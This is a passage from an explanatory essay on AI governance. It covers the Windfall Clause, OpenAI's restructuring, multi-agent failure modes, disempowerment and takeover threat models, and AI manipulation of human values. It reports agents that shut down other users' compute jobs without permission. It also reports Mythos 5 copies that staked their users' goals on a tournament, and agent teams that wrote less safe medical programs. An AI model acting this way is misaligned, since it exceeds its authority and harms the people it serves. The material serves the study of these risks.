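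The proposal's main legal argument is that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors make it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when one valuation put the company at only $100 million. The options eventually brought him over $5.3 billion before tax, which would have been absurd pay for the head of such a small company. They were reasonable when Facebook granted them because nobody knew they would be worth so much.

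Suppose that a firm in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year under the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues reduce the value of each payment by 10 percent for every year of delay and arrive at a present cost of about $650 million. (The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion.) They compare the $650 million with the $447 million in cash that the drug company Gilead, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year. The clause is cheaper than this comparison suggests, because the $650 million is the cost of the whole promise and Gilead's gift covered only one year.

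The expected cost of signing the Windfall Clause rises as a windfall becomes closer and more likely. A firm with an even chance of starting to earn windfall profits next year would face an expected cost of about $2.4 trillion. Its directors would find it much harder to defend signing, and its shareholders would have a much better reason to sue. The most important companies to include should therefore sign earliest, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues described the project as time-sensitive. They also noted that a company's willingness to sign is evidence that its directors do not expect a windfall soon.

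*The Windfall Clause* argues that the promise would be hard to undo once a firm has signed. Shareholders in Delaware generally have three years to challenge such a decision, and courts there are reluctant to take away the contractual rights of an innocent third party, here the recipients. No court has ruled on a clause like this, so the analysis remains a prediction. The report also looks briefly at Chinese law, which encourages companies to bear social responsibilities, but stresses that no one on the team was an expert on it.

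A firm might sign to win goodwill from customers and staff. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than companies with a poor one. That could matter a lot to an AI developer, because leading researchers are scarce and expensive. A firm might also sign to protect itself from governments. If one company became very rich while millions lost their jobs, voters might demand that the state tax it heavily or seize it, and foreign governments would have less reason to object to this if their own citizens got nothing from the company. The firm would get these benefits as soon as it signed, but would pay only if it succeeded.

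### Who would spend the money?

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible recipients of the gains. One is a fund whose expert managers pay for whatever does the most good per dollar. Another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third would pay teams to use AI on problems such as disease and pollution, guided by the United Nations' development goals.

The expert fund would probably do the most good, because money helps people most in the poorest countries. But people elsewhere might resent getting nothing from a technology that had put them out of work. The trust is easier to defend as fair, but it would spread the money thinly and would not pay for things that benefit everybody at once, such as research. Guaranteeing each country a minimum would make the expert fund more acceptable but somewhat less effective.

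People could have an incentive to corrupt any of these bodies. The proposed safeguards include managers from many countries, a ban on managers approving grants that mainly benefit their own country, and an outside party with a contractual right to sue if the managers misuse the money. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest letting the public elect some of the decision-makers.

Even with these safeguards, the clause leaves a private company in control of the AI. The team acknowledge this and say they largely avoided the question of who should control advanced AI. They propose, partly for legal reasons, that any shares given to the recipients carry no votes, so the public would receive money from the technology without any say in what it does.

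### Evasion, taxes and investment

O'Keefe and colleagues considered several ways a firm might avoid keeping its promise. It might move profits to a subsidiary, so the clause should count the profits of the whole group. If it sold its AI to a company that had not signed the clause, the sale price would count as profit, and the firm would owe a share of it.

*The Windfall Clause* has a weaker answer to a firm that refuses to pay. A company earning several percent of the world's output would be among the world's most powerful organisations, and it might bribe judges or overwhelm the courts with AI lawyers. The paper suggests choosing courts in countries with strong legal systems, making the firm pay the recipients' legal fees, and giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the firm in court. But it acknowledges that no contract can guarantee the rule of law. The clause would therefore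 work best if the firm were very rich but still had to obey a government.

Investors pose another problem, because they may prefer a company that hasn't promised to give its profits away. The clause could then help the least public-spirited developer to win. O'Keefe and colleagues considered exempting new shares, so that new investors would not bear the cost. In a comment on *FHI Report*, the forum post that announced the proposal, a former equity analyst explained how a firm could exploit this exemption. Three founders could sign the clause, then sell exempt shares to investors and pay their staff in more of them. By the time the company went public, the original shares might be only 1 percent of the total, and the company could buy them back. The reply on behalf of the proposal was that later feedback favoured a different method, in which the firm issues special low-value shares when it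 signs, to be held by a trust.

A commenter called Larks objected that the clause would discourage investment and so make everybody poorer in the long run. In Larks's example, a project that returns 20 percent before tax returns only 5 percent after a 25 percent tax and a 50 percent donation, too little to justify the risk. But the 50 percent rate applies only to profits above a tenth of gross world product. At the 20 percent rate, the project would still return 11 percent. The reply to Larks was that the clause would discourage some innovation, but that its benefits probably outweighed this.

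Taxation is the most obvious alternative. Elected governments have a better claim than a private charity to decide how to spend the money, and they are better at making companies pay. O'Keefe and colleagues agree, and would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause. But a national tax mostly benefits the nation that collects it, and the richest AI companies will probably be in countries that are already rich. Partnership on AI (2021), a nonprofit of AI companies and civil society groups, observed that no globally inclusive system for taxing and redistributing income existed. It thought the political work of creating one would very likely lag behind the technology, if it happened at all.

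This reply is in some tension with one reason for a firm to sign, which is that its promise may persuade governments not to tax or seize its profits. If a donation of 10 percent headed off a tax of 40 percent, the firm would keep more money and the public would get less. On the forum, Larks complained that the proposal seemed to promise firms lower taxes in one passage and deny doing so in another. The response was that the clause could not legally prevent a tax but might make one less likely. Whether that is good for the public depends on which country would have collected the tax, since people in other countries might benefit from the donation but not from the tax.

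### When would rivals join?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* takes the race model, in which a leader gives up safety to stay ahead, and adds a clause that makes the winner share the prize. Sharing makes losing less painful, so enmity falls and the leader can be safer. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so none of them has to fear being the only one bound by it.

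The result depends on how the firms feel about the donations. The model assigns them a "donation enmity" from 0, if a firm values money given to good causes as highly as winning the money itself, to 1, if it thinks the donation no better than a disaster. If the firms pledge a share *t* of the prize and have a donation enmity of *d*, the clause multiplies the enmity between them by

(1 − *t*) / (1 − *td*).

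In the earlier race, where the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the firms pledge half the prize and have a donation enmity of 0.2, enmity falls to 0.56 and the chance of disaster to 46 percent. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.49, even though it gives away half its winnings, because it is much more likely to survive.

Firms are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous, because they have more to gain from safety. In a race between two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, both will pledge the whole prize if their donation enmity is 0.4 or less. With more competitors, they will accept donations they like less. Learning who is ahead often gives firms more reason to join, so those that sign early would rarely want to cancel the clause later, though the leader might want to weaken it.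 A leader so far ahead that it already takes every precaution gains nothing from the clause.

A firm that cares only about its own profits has a donation enmity of 1. The formula then gives an enmity of 1 whatever the firms pledge, so pledging costs them money without making anyone safer. The hopeful result applies only to firms that already see real value in the causes they would fund. It also requires large pledges. If the firms in the example pledged 10 percent of the prize, which is roughly what the illustrative rates take from a profit of $5 trillion, the chance of disaster would fall only from 70 to 67 percent. To make a race much safer, a clause would have to be much more generous than the one O'Keefe and colleagues sketched.

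### What companies did

The closest thing to a Windfall Clause at a leading developer was OpenAI's profit cap. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a company that could raise money from investors. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap gave some legal backing to the promise in OpenAI's Charter to use AI for everyone's benefit.

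In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control and received a stake of about 26 percent, which OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion. The foundation will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

If OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, the foundation may well be better off under this arrangement, because it owns a large stake from the start. But in an enormous success, say one in which a first-round investor's $10 million grew to $10 billion, the investor would have kept $1 billion under the cap and the nonprofit would have received the other $9 billion. An ordinary shareholder keeps all $10 billion. OpenAI had created the limit on private gains for this situation, and the restructuring removed it, though the additional shares may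 make up part of the difference.

OpenAI removed the cap after six years, long before it earned anything like a windfall. The nonprofit that stood to benefit from the cap agreed to its removal, and the same board governed both the nonprofit and the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and let it proceed. A Windfall Clause would need a recipient independent enough to refuse such a change.

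No leading AI developer is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. The companies closest to a windfall now have the most to lose by signing, as O'Keefe and colleagues expected, and the time when signing would have cost them little may have passed.

Much of the money from AI may go to a company that the proposal was not really aimed at, such as Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use. Suppose Nvidia earned $65 billion before tax in one quarter. At that rate it would earn $260 billion a year, which is 0.22 percent of gross world product if that is about $120 trillion, and more than three times Apple's share in 2018. Nvidia would fall in the band with a 1 percent rate and would owe about $1.4 billion a year. It would have to earn more than four times as much to reach the windfall threshold.

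O'Keefe and colleagues wrote the clause for firms that build or use AI systems capable of earning a windfall. Nvidia makes most of its money by selling equipment to such firms. If only AI developers signed, competition among them could keep their profits low while a supplier that hadn't signed collected much of the gain. A better clause would cover any company whose profits depend heavily on AI.

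### How fast could jobs disappear?

The clause pays out only if some firm becomes enormously profitable, but workers could lose their jobs long before that. Korinek and Stiglitz cite a warning by Frey and Osborne that advances in AI and related fields put 47 percent of American jobs at risk of automation. When they wrote in 2017, measured productivity was growing slowly, and they thought the disruption might be mild if AI spread through the economy at that pace. But slow growth at first is weak evidence about what comes later. Computers also had little visible effect on productivity in the 1980s, and a significant rise came only in the 1990s, after companies had kept investing and reorganised their work.

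Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons why unemployment might follow. During the transition, jobs may vanish faster than workers can find new ones. Employers may also keep wages above the level at which everyone could find work, because workers who feel fairly paid try harder. In the extreme case, a person's work would be worth too little to cover their cost of living. Since jobs can give people meaning as well as money, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that subsidising work may do more good than simply redistributing income, unless attitudes to work change.

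## Could many aligned systems still produce a bad outcome together?

If AI does most of the work in an economy, AI systems will deal mostly with one another. A buyer's AI will negotiate with a seller's, and a bank's trading system will react to those of other banks. Each system may do exactly what its own user wants, but the result may still be bad for all the users because it also depends on how the systems affect one another.

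### From one user to many

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) treat the use of AI as delegating tasks to machines. Andrew Critch worked at the same Berkeley centre as Shah, and David Krueger at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They classify delegation by the number of people and the number of AI systems, counting the people first. In single/single delegation, one person, or an institution united enough to act like one, uses one system. Examples of the other types are a general commanding a fleet of drones (single/multi), a committee sharing one AI adviser (multi/single), and a stock market full of competing trading programs (multi/multi).

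Alignment research usually studies the single/single case, in which one person delegates to one AI. Critch and Krueger accept that this case is hard, but they expect it to be a short stage. Once one person can reliably delegate to a powerful AI, outsiders will want a share of control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and other laboratories will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this prediction the "multiplicity thesis".

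Extra systems cause new problems even when they all have the same owner. A shutdown procedure that is safe for one AI may be dangerous if every AI follows it at once, just as a hospital can manage when one doctor takes a sick day but not when all of them take the same one. A partial shutdown could be worse, because the systems still running may depend on the ones that stopped. Taking off is normally safe for a pilot, but not if the air traffic controllers have just gone on strike.

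### Two loyal lawyers

When the systems have different owners, their owners' interests may also conflict. Suppose Ana and Ben are in a legal dispute over £100,000, and each has an AI lawyer. Each AI can argue the case plainly, at no cost, or fight hard with every possible motion and expert report, which costs its user £20,000. If both AIs do the same thing, each side has an even chance of winning. If only one fights hard, its side wins 90 percent of the time. On average, Ana and Ben can expect these amounts:

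| | Ben's AI argues plainly | Ben's AI fights hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's AI argues plainly** | Ana £50,000, Ben £50,000 | Ana £10,000, Ben £70,000 |
| **Ana's AI fights hard** | Ana £70,000, Ben £10,000 | Ana £30,000, Ben £30,000 |

Whatever Ben's AI does, Ana is £20,000 better off if hers fights hard, and the same is true for Ben. Both AIs therefore fight hard, and each user expects £30,000 instead of the £50,000 they would expect if neither AI did. Neither AI has misunderstood its user or made a mistake, so better alignment would not help.

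An enforceable agreement to argue plainly would help, and so would a fine of more than £20,000 for fighting hard. Ana and Ben would both want the agreement, so AIs aligned with them have good reason to look for one. Whether they succeed depends on enforcement, which alignment alone doesn't provide: each side must be able to check what the other is doing, and someone must be willing to punish cheating.

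### Disasters that no one developer causes

Critch and Krueger were mainly concerned with human extinction. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of people could stop or reverse the change. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complex food, whereas machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. They therefore think that a prepotent technology would probably kill everyone unless people made a great effort to keep it safe. The technology could be a population of AI systems, with nobody responsible for making that effort.

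One of Critch and Krueger's scenarios is uncoordinated development. Group A runs a powerful system that manages machine-learning projects online but lacks one important ability. Group B then publishes an algorithm that provides this ability, and A's system finds it and becomes prepotent. Neither group built the combined technology or checked that it was safe. Critch and Krueger compare this to carbon emissions, where each country follows its own economic interests and the danger comes from all the countries' emissions together. However, the scenario relies partly on a failure of alignment. If A's system were still trying to do what Group A wanted, it would have a reason to ask before making such a change to itself.

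Their scenario of economic displacement relies less on such a failure. Idealistic founders might set up companies run entirely by AI, perhaps to make finance or manufacturing more efficient. Other such companies could mine ore, drill for oil and manage forests. If these companies could meet all of each other's needs, they could keep growing without human workers or customers. People would then have nothing to offer in exchange for clean air or food, and the companies might use up resources or pollute the planet until nobody could live on it. But an AI company that serves human shareholders would have to stop if the shareholders told it to. The scenario therefore depends on companies that no human owner controls, or on owners who won't slow down because they would fall behind their competitors.

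Critch and Krueger name other social conditions that would make a catastrophe more likely, including races between developers, people growing weaker as machines do more for them, and the loss of sensible public discussion about AI risk. Discussion might suffer if there are too many false alarms, or if opinions split along party lines, as they have on climate change.

They do not predict that any of this will happen, and they give evidence on both sides. As a reason for optimism, they cite governments' 1987 agreement to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. As a reason for concern, they cite the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when competing trading programs helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices. The crash is also some reason for optimism, since prices recovered most of their losses within the hour and regulators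 then introduced new automatic trading halts. But people could repair the damage only because it was reversible and they could pause the market. A physical economy that ran at machine speed might be much harder to pause.

### Why better alignment might leave less time

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), Critch argues that progress on alignment is not enough to prevent an existential catastrophe and generally does not help much. Companies want AI products that do what customers ask, so they will release powerful systems sooner if researchers make alignment easier. Governments would then have less time to agree on treaties about how to use these systems.

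His forecast of what he calls the "alignment revolution" goes roughly as follows:

1. A company learns to build very powerful AI that reliably serves individual users. It will probably sell this AI instead of hoarding it, because sales bring in money and information, and because politicians and the public will resent a company that keeps such a technology to itself.
2. Many people and firms therefore get aligned AI at about the same time.
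3. Their systems make society much more complicated, so people find it harder to follow important developments or to hold the economy accountable for keeping them happy and alive.
4. Events move too fast for humans to monitor, so other algorithms must do it. An "algorithmic society" needs an "algorithmic government".
5. Existing law is not developed enough to manage such an economy stably.

Critch thought current legal norms were much better than what many computer scientists naively proposed, and he did not want them to replace the law. He wanted more work in fields such as computational social choice, which studies how algorithms can turn many people's preferences into a group decision. He also thought leaving these questions to future AI systems would be a terrible idea, because people who had not worked on the questions would be less able to tell whether the systems' answers made sense.

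Laws work better when one party is clearly responsible for a harm. They have particular trouble with what Critch calls "multilateral externalities", which are harms to outsiders that arise when two or more parties interact. If Ana's and Ben's AI lawyers fill the court's calendar with motions, other people will wait longer for their trials. Neither AI has caused the whole delay, and each can blame the other.

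OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra somewhat supports Critch's claim about timing, since a better alignment method might have let the company release the model as planned. But the delay lasted only a few weeks, which is very little time to negotiate a treaty. The method would also have made the released model safer. Critch's conclusion follows only if the lost time matters more than the extra safety, and he estimates neither.

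The third and fifth steps also assume that AI will make society more complicated faster than it improves people's ability to understand and govern it. Christiano commented on the post that aligned AI could help people negotiate and draft agreements. Critch answered that increasing everyone's individual power to act does not automatically make society healthier. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, with behaviour that outsiders can inspect and recognise as fair. If outsiders cannot tell what a powerful system is doing, they may fight over it even if it is harmless.

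### Value erosion

Value erosion, the fourth danger on Dafoe's 2018 list, results from the same kind of competition as the dispute between Ana's and Ben's lawyers, but happens more slowly. In 2020, Dafoe explained it as a generalisation of the race to build AI, since competition can push people to give up not only safety but anything they value if keeping it puts them at a disadvantage. Dafoe suggested that global economic competition might already be eroding privacy and relative equality.

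Ruthless companies could come to dominate an economy even if every company's AI were perfectly aligned and nobody changed their mind. Suppose that ruthless companies own 1 percent of an economy, reinvest everything and grow by 10 percent a year. Considerate companies own the rest, but they spend more on their workers and neighbours and grow by 5 percent. The ruthless companies would own half the economy after about a century and 99 percent after two. If AI compressed a year's growth into five weeks, they would own half in about ten years.

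The considerate companies in this example still grow by 5 percent a year, but their share of the total shrinks. This may not matter much if they can go on operating as they like, but it matters a lot if the largest companies can buy up scarce land, write the laws or win a war.

Considerate companies could also protect themselves by reinvesting as much as the ruthless ones now and giving to good causes, such as museums, later. Christiano made a more general version of this point in 2019, when he discussed whether people with aligned AI could copy whatever strategies their competitors used. But companies can't postpone acting on some values, such as treating this year's workers decently. A law requiring every company to treat its workers well would remove the ruthless companies' advantage, at least in the countries that enforced it.

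### Would institutions stop needing people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, extends this worry to how humanity as a whole could lose control. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they depended on people. Companies needed workers and customers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people chose to repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people.

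Kulveit and colleagues think a bad outcome could happen without the kind of ruler or plot that Dafoe and Forethought describe. A company would automate because its rivals did. A government that collected most of its taxes from AI companies would listen more to those companies. These changes could reinforce one another, for example if rich AI companies paid for lobbying and media that made further automation seem desirable. At some point people might be unable to reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its developer's intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

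In a comment on the paper's announcement, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that this process could happen if researchers solved the alignment of individual systems at little extra cost. He argued that people with capable, loyal AI advisers could ask them what was going wrong and what to do about it. He was more worried that some people would use AI to seize power from the rest.

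His objection is strongest for people who own a lot of AI or have a vote that still counts, because they could act if their advisers warned them that they were losing influence. It is weaker for somebody with no job, no property and a vote the government can safely ignore, because good advice doesn't give that person any power. Even the owners could be in Ana and Ben's position, with every adviser explaining that automation is bad for the group but that its own client will lose by stopping first. An adviser could then propose an agreement, so the dispute is largely about how often such agreements would succeed.

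### Agreements between machines

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (December 2020), by Dafoe, Edward Hughes and colleagues, proposed a field of research on how AI could help people and machines find such agreements. The paper grouped the necessary abilities under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Ana's AI has to understand what Ben wants and what his AI is likely to do. The two AIs must exchange information that each has reason to believe. They need a way to commit to arguing plainly, such as a contract, or a reputation that they would lose by cheating. Institutions, such as a court that limits the number of motions, can make cooperation the better choice even for litigants who have never met.

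Critch and Krueger suggest that two laboratories could commit by giving each other partial control over how they use a dangerous technology, perhaps including the power to shut it down. Each would then have less reason to race or to fear the other. But a laboratory could also use this power for blackmail, especially once many people relied on the technology.

Jesse Clifton, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, concentrated on the worst cases in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020). His research agenda draws on a theory of war from political science about why two sides might fail to agree on a settlement. Since fighting wastes resources, there is usually some settlement that both sides should prefer to a fight. In the lawyers' dispute, each side expects £30,000 from fighting, so both would gain from any division of the £100,000 that gives each more than £30,000.

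One reason is private information. If Ana and Ben each have secret evidence and each believe they have an 80 percent chance of winning, each expects £60,000 from fighting, so no division of the money will satisfy both. AI lawyers might solve this by showing their evidence to a neutral program that reveals only the resulting odds.

Two sides may also fight because one doesn't trust the other to keep a promise. AIs might be better than people at making believable promises, because one program could let another inspect its code. But this ability is dangerous when they use it to make threats. Suppose each AI irrevocably commits to accepting no less than £60,000, to frighten the other into giving way. If each commits before learning that the other has, they will have to fight.

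Clifton also discusses "surrogate goals", which are meant to make threats less harmful. Ana could have her AI treat the destruction of a worthless token as it would treat harm to her. An extortionist would then have as much to gain by threatening the token as by threatening Ana, and she would lose nothing if the extortionist carried out a failed threat against the token. This works only if the extortionist believes that the AI cares about the token. Ana must also be sure that her AI will not give in more easily than before, since that would encourage more threats.

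Better cooperation between AI systems can harm people who aren't party to it. Two shops' AIs could cooperate to keep prices high, and an alliance of states could use its members' AI to coerce everyone else. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested that researchers study it along with the benefits.

Some AI systems can already negotiate agreements of this kind. *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a forum post about research that Anthropic published in August 2026, describes a test in which several copies of its model Mythos 5 had conflicting goals for the same software. The agents eventually realised that the others were not hostile and proposed a tournament to see whose version ran best. They held it and let the winner take over the software. The losers kept to the agreement even though it meant giving up what their users had asked for. The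 group avoided a fight, but a user on the losing side might reasonably ask whether the agent had been authorised to risk the whole project on a tournament.

### What happened when agents worked together

Two experiments compared groups of AI agents with a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) followed up *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In *Aligning AI Teams*, every agent worked for the same user (single/multi delegation), so conflicting interests cannot explain its results.

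In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The user wanted the program to catch at least 95 percent of cases but spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. A program that treated 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the target, and nobody else would still cost $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the task to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They ran most versions about 30 times.

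Programs written by teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single Mythos Preview. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

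Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Team members were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap, but much less in the news task. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, let it change anybody's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

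The user had asked for both low costs and safety, so a team that put more weight on costs was not clearly disobedient. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as their standard because it shows what the model does when it has all the information and responsibility. Their results, which cover only Anthropic's models, show that a team can make a much more dangerous choice than any of its members would make alone.

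Similar systems can also cause trouble by all making the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), AI agents that received the same warning kept avoiding the less crowded road. People's choices varied more, so they spread out more evenly. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, but no agent did. If millions of people relied on copies of a few models, an error that would be harmless in one adviser could affect a whole city.

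*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to the multi/multi case. It gave each user a separate agent and made the users compete for something scarce. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers tried to get their fixes into a software release before a deadline, and patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic. In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged shared meals and trips. The study covered 77 scenarios, with up to five models taking part in each setting. It compared these teams of agents, which could message one another, with a single agent that acted for all the users.

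The single agent did better in every setting. For Anthropic's two models, the average results in the first three were:

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release: share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
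| Clinic: urgent patient seen and displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent met this request about twice as often as the teams did.

Some of the failures look like the selfish behaviour in the lawyers' example. When sharing the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it, so a high group score can hide that some users were treated badly.

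Most of the other failures look more like poor teamwork. As the teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. The personal assistants often placed an order before reading a message about what another user wanted. Unlike Ana's and Ben's lawyers, who each served their own user as well as they could, an agent that does nothing fails even its own user. These results are therefore good evidence that success with one user does not carry over to many, but weaker evidence that loyalty caused the harm.

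Simple changes often closed the gap between teams and single agents. With better instructions, the Opus 5 team at the clinic succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the single agent. With a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first, groups of four or eight allocated the computing budget better than a single agent, but groups of sixteen did not. When the assistants had to read their messages before placing an order, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 73 percent of the cases they had previously failed, compared with 46 percent when they tried again without this requirement.

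These simulations covered one night's computing or one morning at a clinic, and a reasonable compromise was usually available. They cannot show whether an economy would drift away from human control over decades, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The agents also had no courts, lasting reputations or future dealings to encourage cooperation, so real institutions might do better. But the experimenters could appoint a leader or change the rules whenever a team failed, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that this will not always be possible in systems that develop on their own. Rival states have no higher authority to appoint a leader. They could all hand their decisions to one AI, but whoever controlled it would have more power than any government has had.

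## Could an aligned AI damage the judgment of the people it serves?

An intent-aligned AI gets its goals from its user, so what it does depends on the user's judgment about what to want. But the AI can change that judgment. Suppose an AI adviser convinces a man that he owes his family nothing, then helps him empty the joint bank account. The AI is doing what he wants, so it is still aligned by Christiano's definition, even if the idea would have horrified him a month earlier.

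Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, described two versions of this danger in a December 2018 forum post called "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety". In the first, an AI damages people's values by accident while trying to help them. In the second, people use their AIs to change one another's values.

### Failures people may share with machines

Dai's first problem relies on an analogy with two common failures of machine learning. Distributional shift is a difference between the situations a system learned from and the ones it later meets. A program that learned to recognise cows from photographs taken in green fields may miss a cow on a beach. An adversarial example is an input chosen or altered to make a system go wrong. Changes too small for a person to see can make a program label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*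 (2021) lists both adversaries and unusual situations among the things models need to withstand.

Dai saw no reason to think human values would be free of similar problems. People acquire their values in a fairly narrow range of circumstances, and an aligned AI could quickly take them far outside it. It might give them so much power, or put them in such strange situations, that their moral development could not keep up. For example, few people have a settled view on whether deleting one of a thousand copies of a person's mind would be murder. Dai thought people's answers based on their values might be essentially random in such cases.

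An AI could invent options that part of a person finds irresistible, such as much more addictive games. If someone asked it for help with a moral question, it might produce a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. Dai suggested that an AI trying to find out what people like most could in effect be searching for adversarial examples.

An AI that searches for the most convincing argument can mislead a reader without any bad intentions. Suppose that one in every thousand possible arguments completely convinces her but contains a mistake she cannot see. If she reads ten arguments at random, she has about a 1 percent chance of seeing one of these. If the AI considers 10,000 arguments and shows her the one she will find most convincing, it will almost certainly show her a mistaken one. But a wider search also finds better sound arguments, so the danger depends on how often the most convincing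 argument is sound.

Dai accepted that new addictions and disruptive technologies would arrive even without AI. He expected AI to make things worse because it would accelerate technological development more than people's understanding of how to handle it.

Russell thinks a crude version of this has already happened on social media. Companies designed algorithms to show users whatever they were most likely to click on. An algorithm can do this better if the user becomes more predictable, and people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so it may learn to make people more extreme. This explains why an algorithm would have an incentive to change people's politics, but it is much harder to establish how far any has done so. These algorithms were also aligned more with advertising revenue than with their users. But Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed* that a system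 that did aim to satisfy its user could take the same shortcut, by gradually changing the user's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Since a person may want different things in 2022 and 2035, he also asks which version of the person a machine should serve, which the definition of intent alignment does not settle.

### Changing other people's values on purpose

Dai's second problem arises when many AIs serve different owners. Each owner can gain by using an AI to change what other people value, even if those people lose more than the owner gains. A government could do this to its citizens, a company could do it to win loyal customers, and a movement could do it to win converts.

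Dai gave two reasons why attackers would have the advantage over defenders. First, an attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the targets have accepted the new values or started to behave in ways that benefit the attacker, and AI systems are good at learning tasks with such a clear test. Second, a defender's AI has to tell manipulation apart from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody knows how to define the difference. The defender could block all messages from outside, including those from other people, who might be repeating what an AI told them, but somebody who never hears another point of view is unlikely to improve their own.

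The other reason is that some people's values are easier to protect. A zealot who thinks that only the glory of his god matters can tell his AI to block anything that might change his mind. Someone who is unsure what is right has to keep listening to other views, so her AI must let some arguments through, and any of them could be an attempt to manipulate her. Dai therefore expected a contest over values to favour people with simple, fixed goals over people with complex values and moral doubts.

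Shah asked why Dai concentrated on values, when competing AIs could do many other bad things even if each was aligned. Dai answered that AIs might solve most such conflicts by cooperating, perhaps by merging into one system that served all their owners. But the terms of any merger would probably reflect how strong each side was beforehand, and the people with moral doubts would start out weaker. Shah preferred to avoid a world of competing superintelligent AIs altogether, though he admitted that this seemed very hard.

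### Can people protect their own judgment?

Dai wrote in the comments under his post that he had raised the parallel with machine learning before and had mostly got no response. He thought the parallel made clear that aligning AI to its users or operators was "likely far from sufficient" to make the combination of humans and AI safe.

Shah considered the analogy weaker than it seemed. People can reason explicitly, and they often know the limits of what they know, so they should be able to notice when something is exploiting a weakness in their thinking. He expected people's quick moral intuitions to be "horribly wrong" outside familiar environments, but he did not think the same was obviously true of careful reasoning.

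Dai replied that careful reasoning might reach the right answer, given enough time and friendly people to discuss it with, but that it was often wrong until then. Perhaps only the few people who are especially good at it would ever get there. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, and people feel confused when the two disagree. But the check fails if both are wrong in the same direction, as when someone argues their way to a conclusion they already like. It also fails if someone is so confident in one that they override the other. Dai suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases in which human manipulators had got past this check, and he doubted that it would hold against a much more powerful persuader.

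Shah agreed on balance that persuasive but wrong arguments probably exist. But he saw an important difference between people and image-recognition programs. Human reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one in which humans evolved, whereas the programs can fail on pictures almost identical to those they learned from. That record is a good reason to doubt Dai's more pessimistic suggestion that people behave sensibly only within a small region of possible situations and badly all around it. It is less reassuring about deliberate manipulation, because nobody in those new environments had a superhuman machine to look for the weak points in other people's reasoning.

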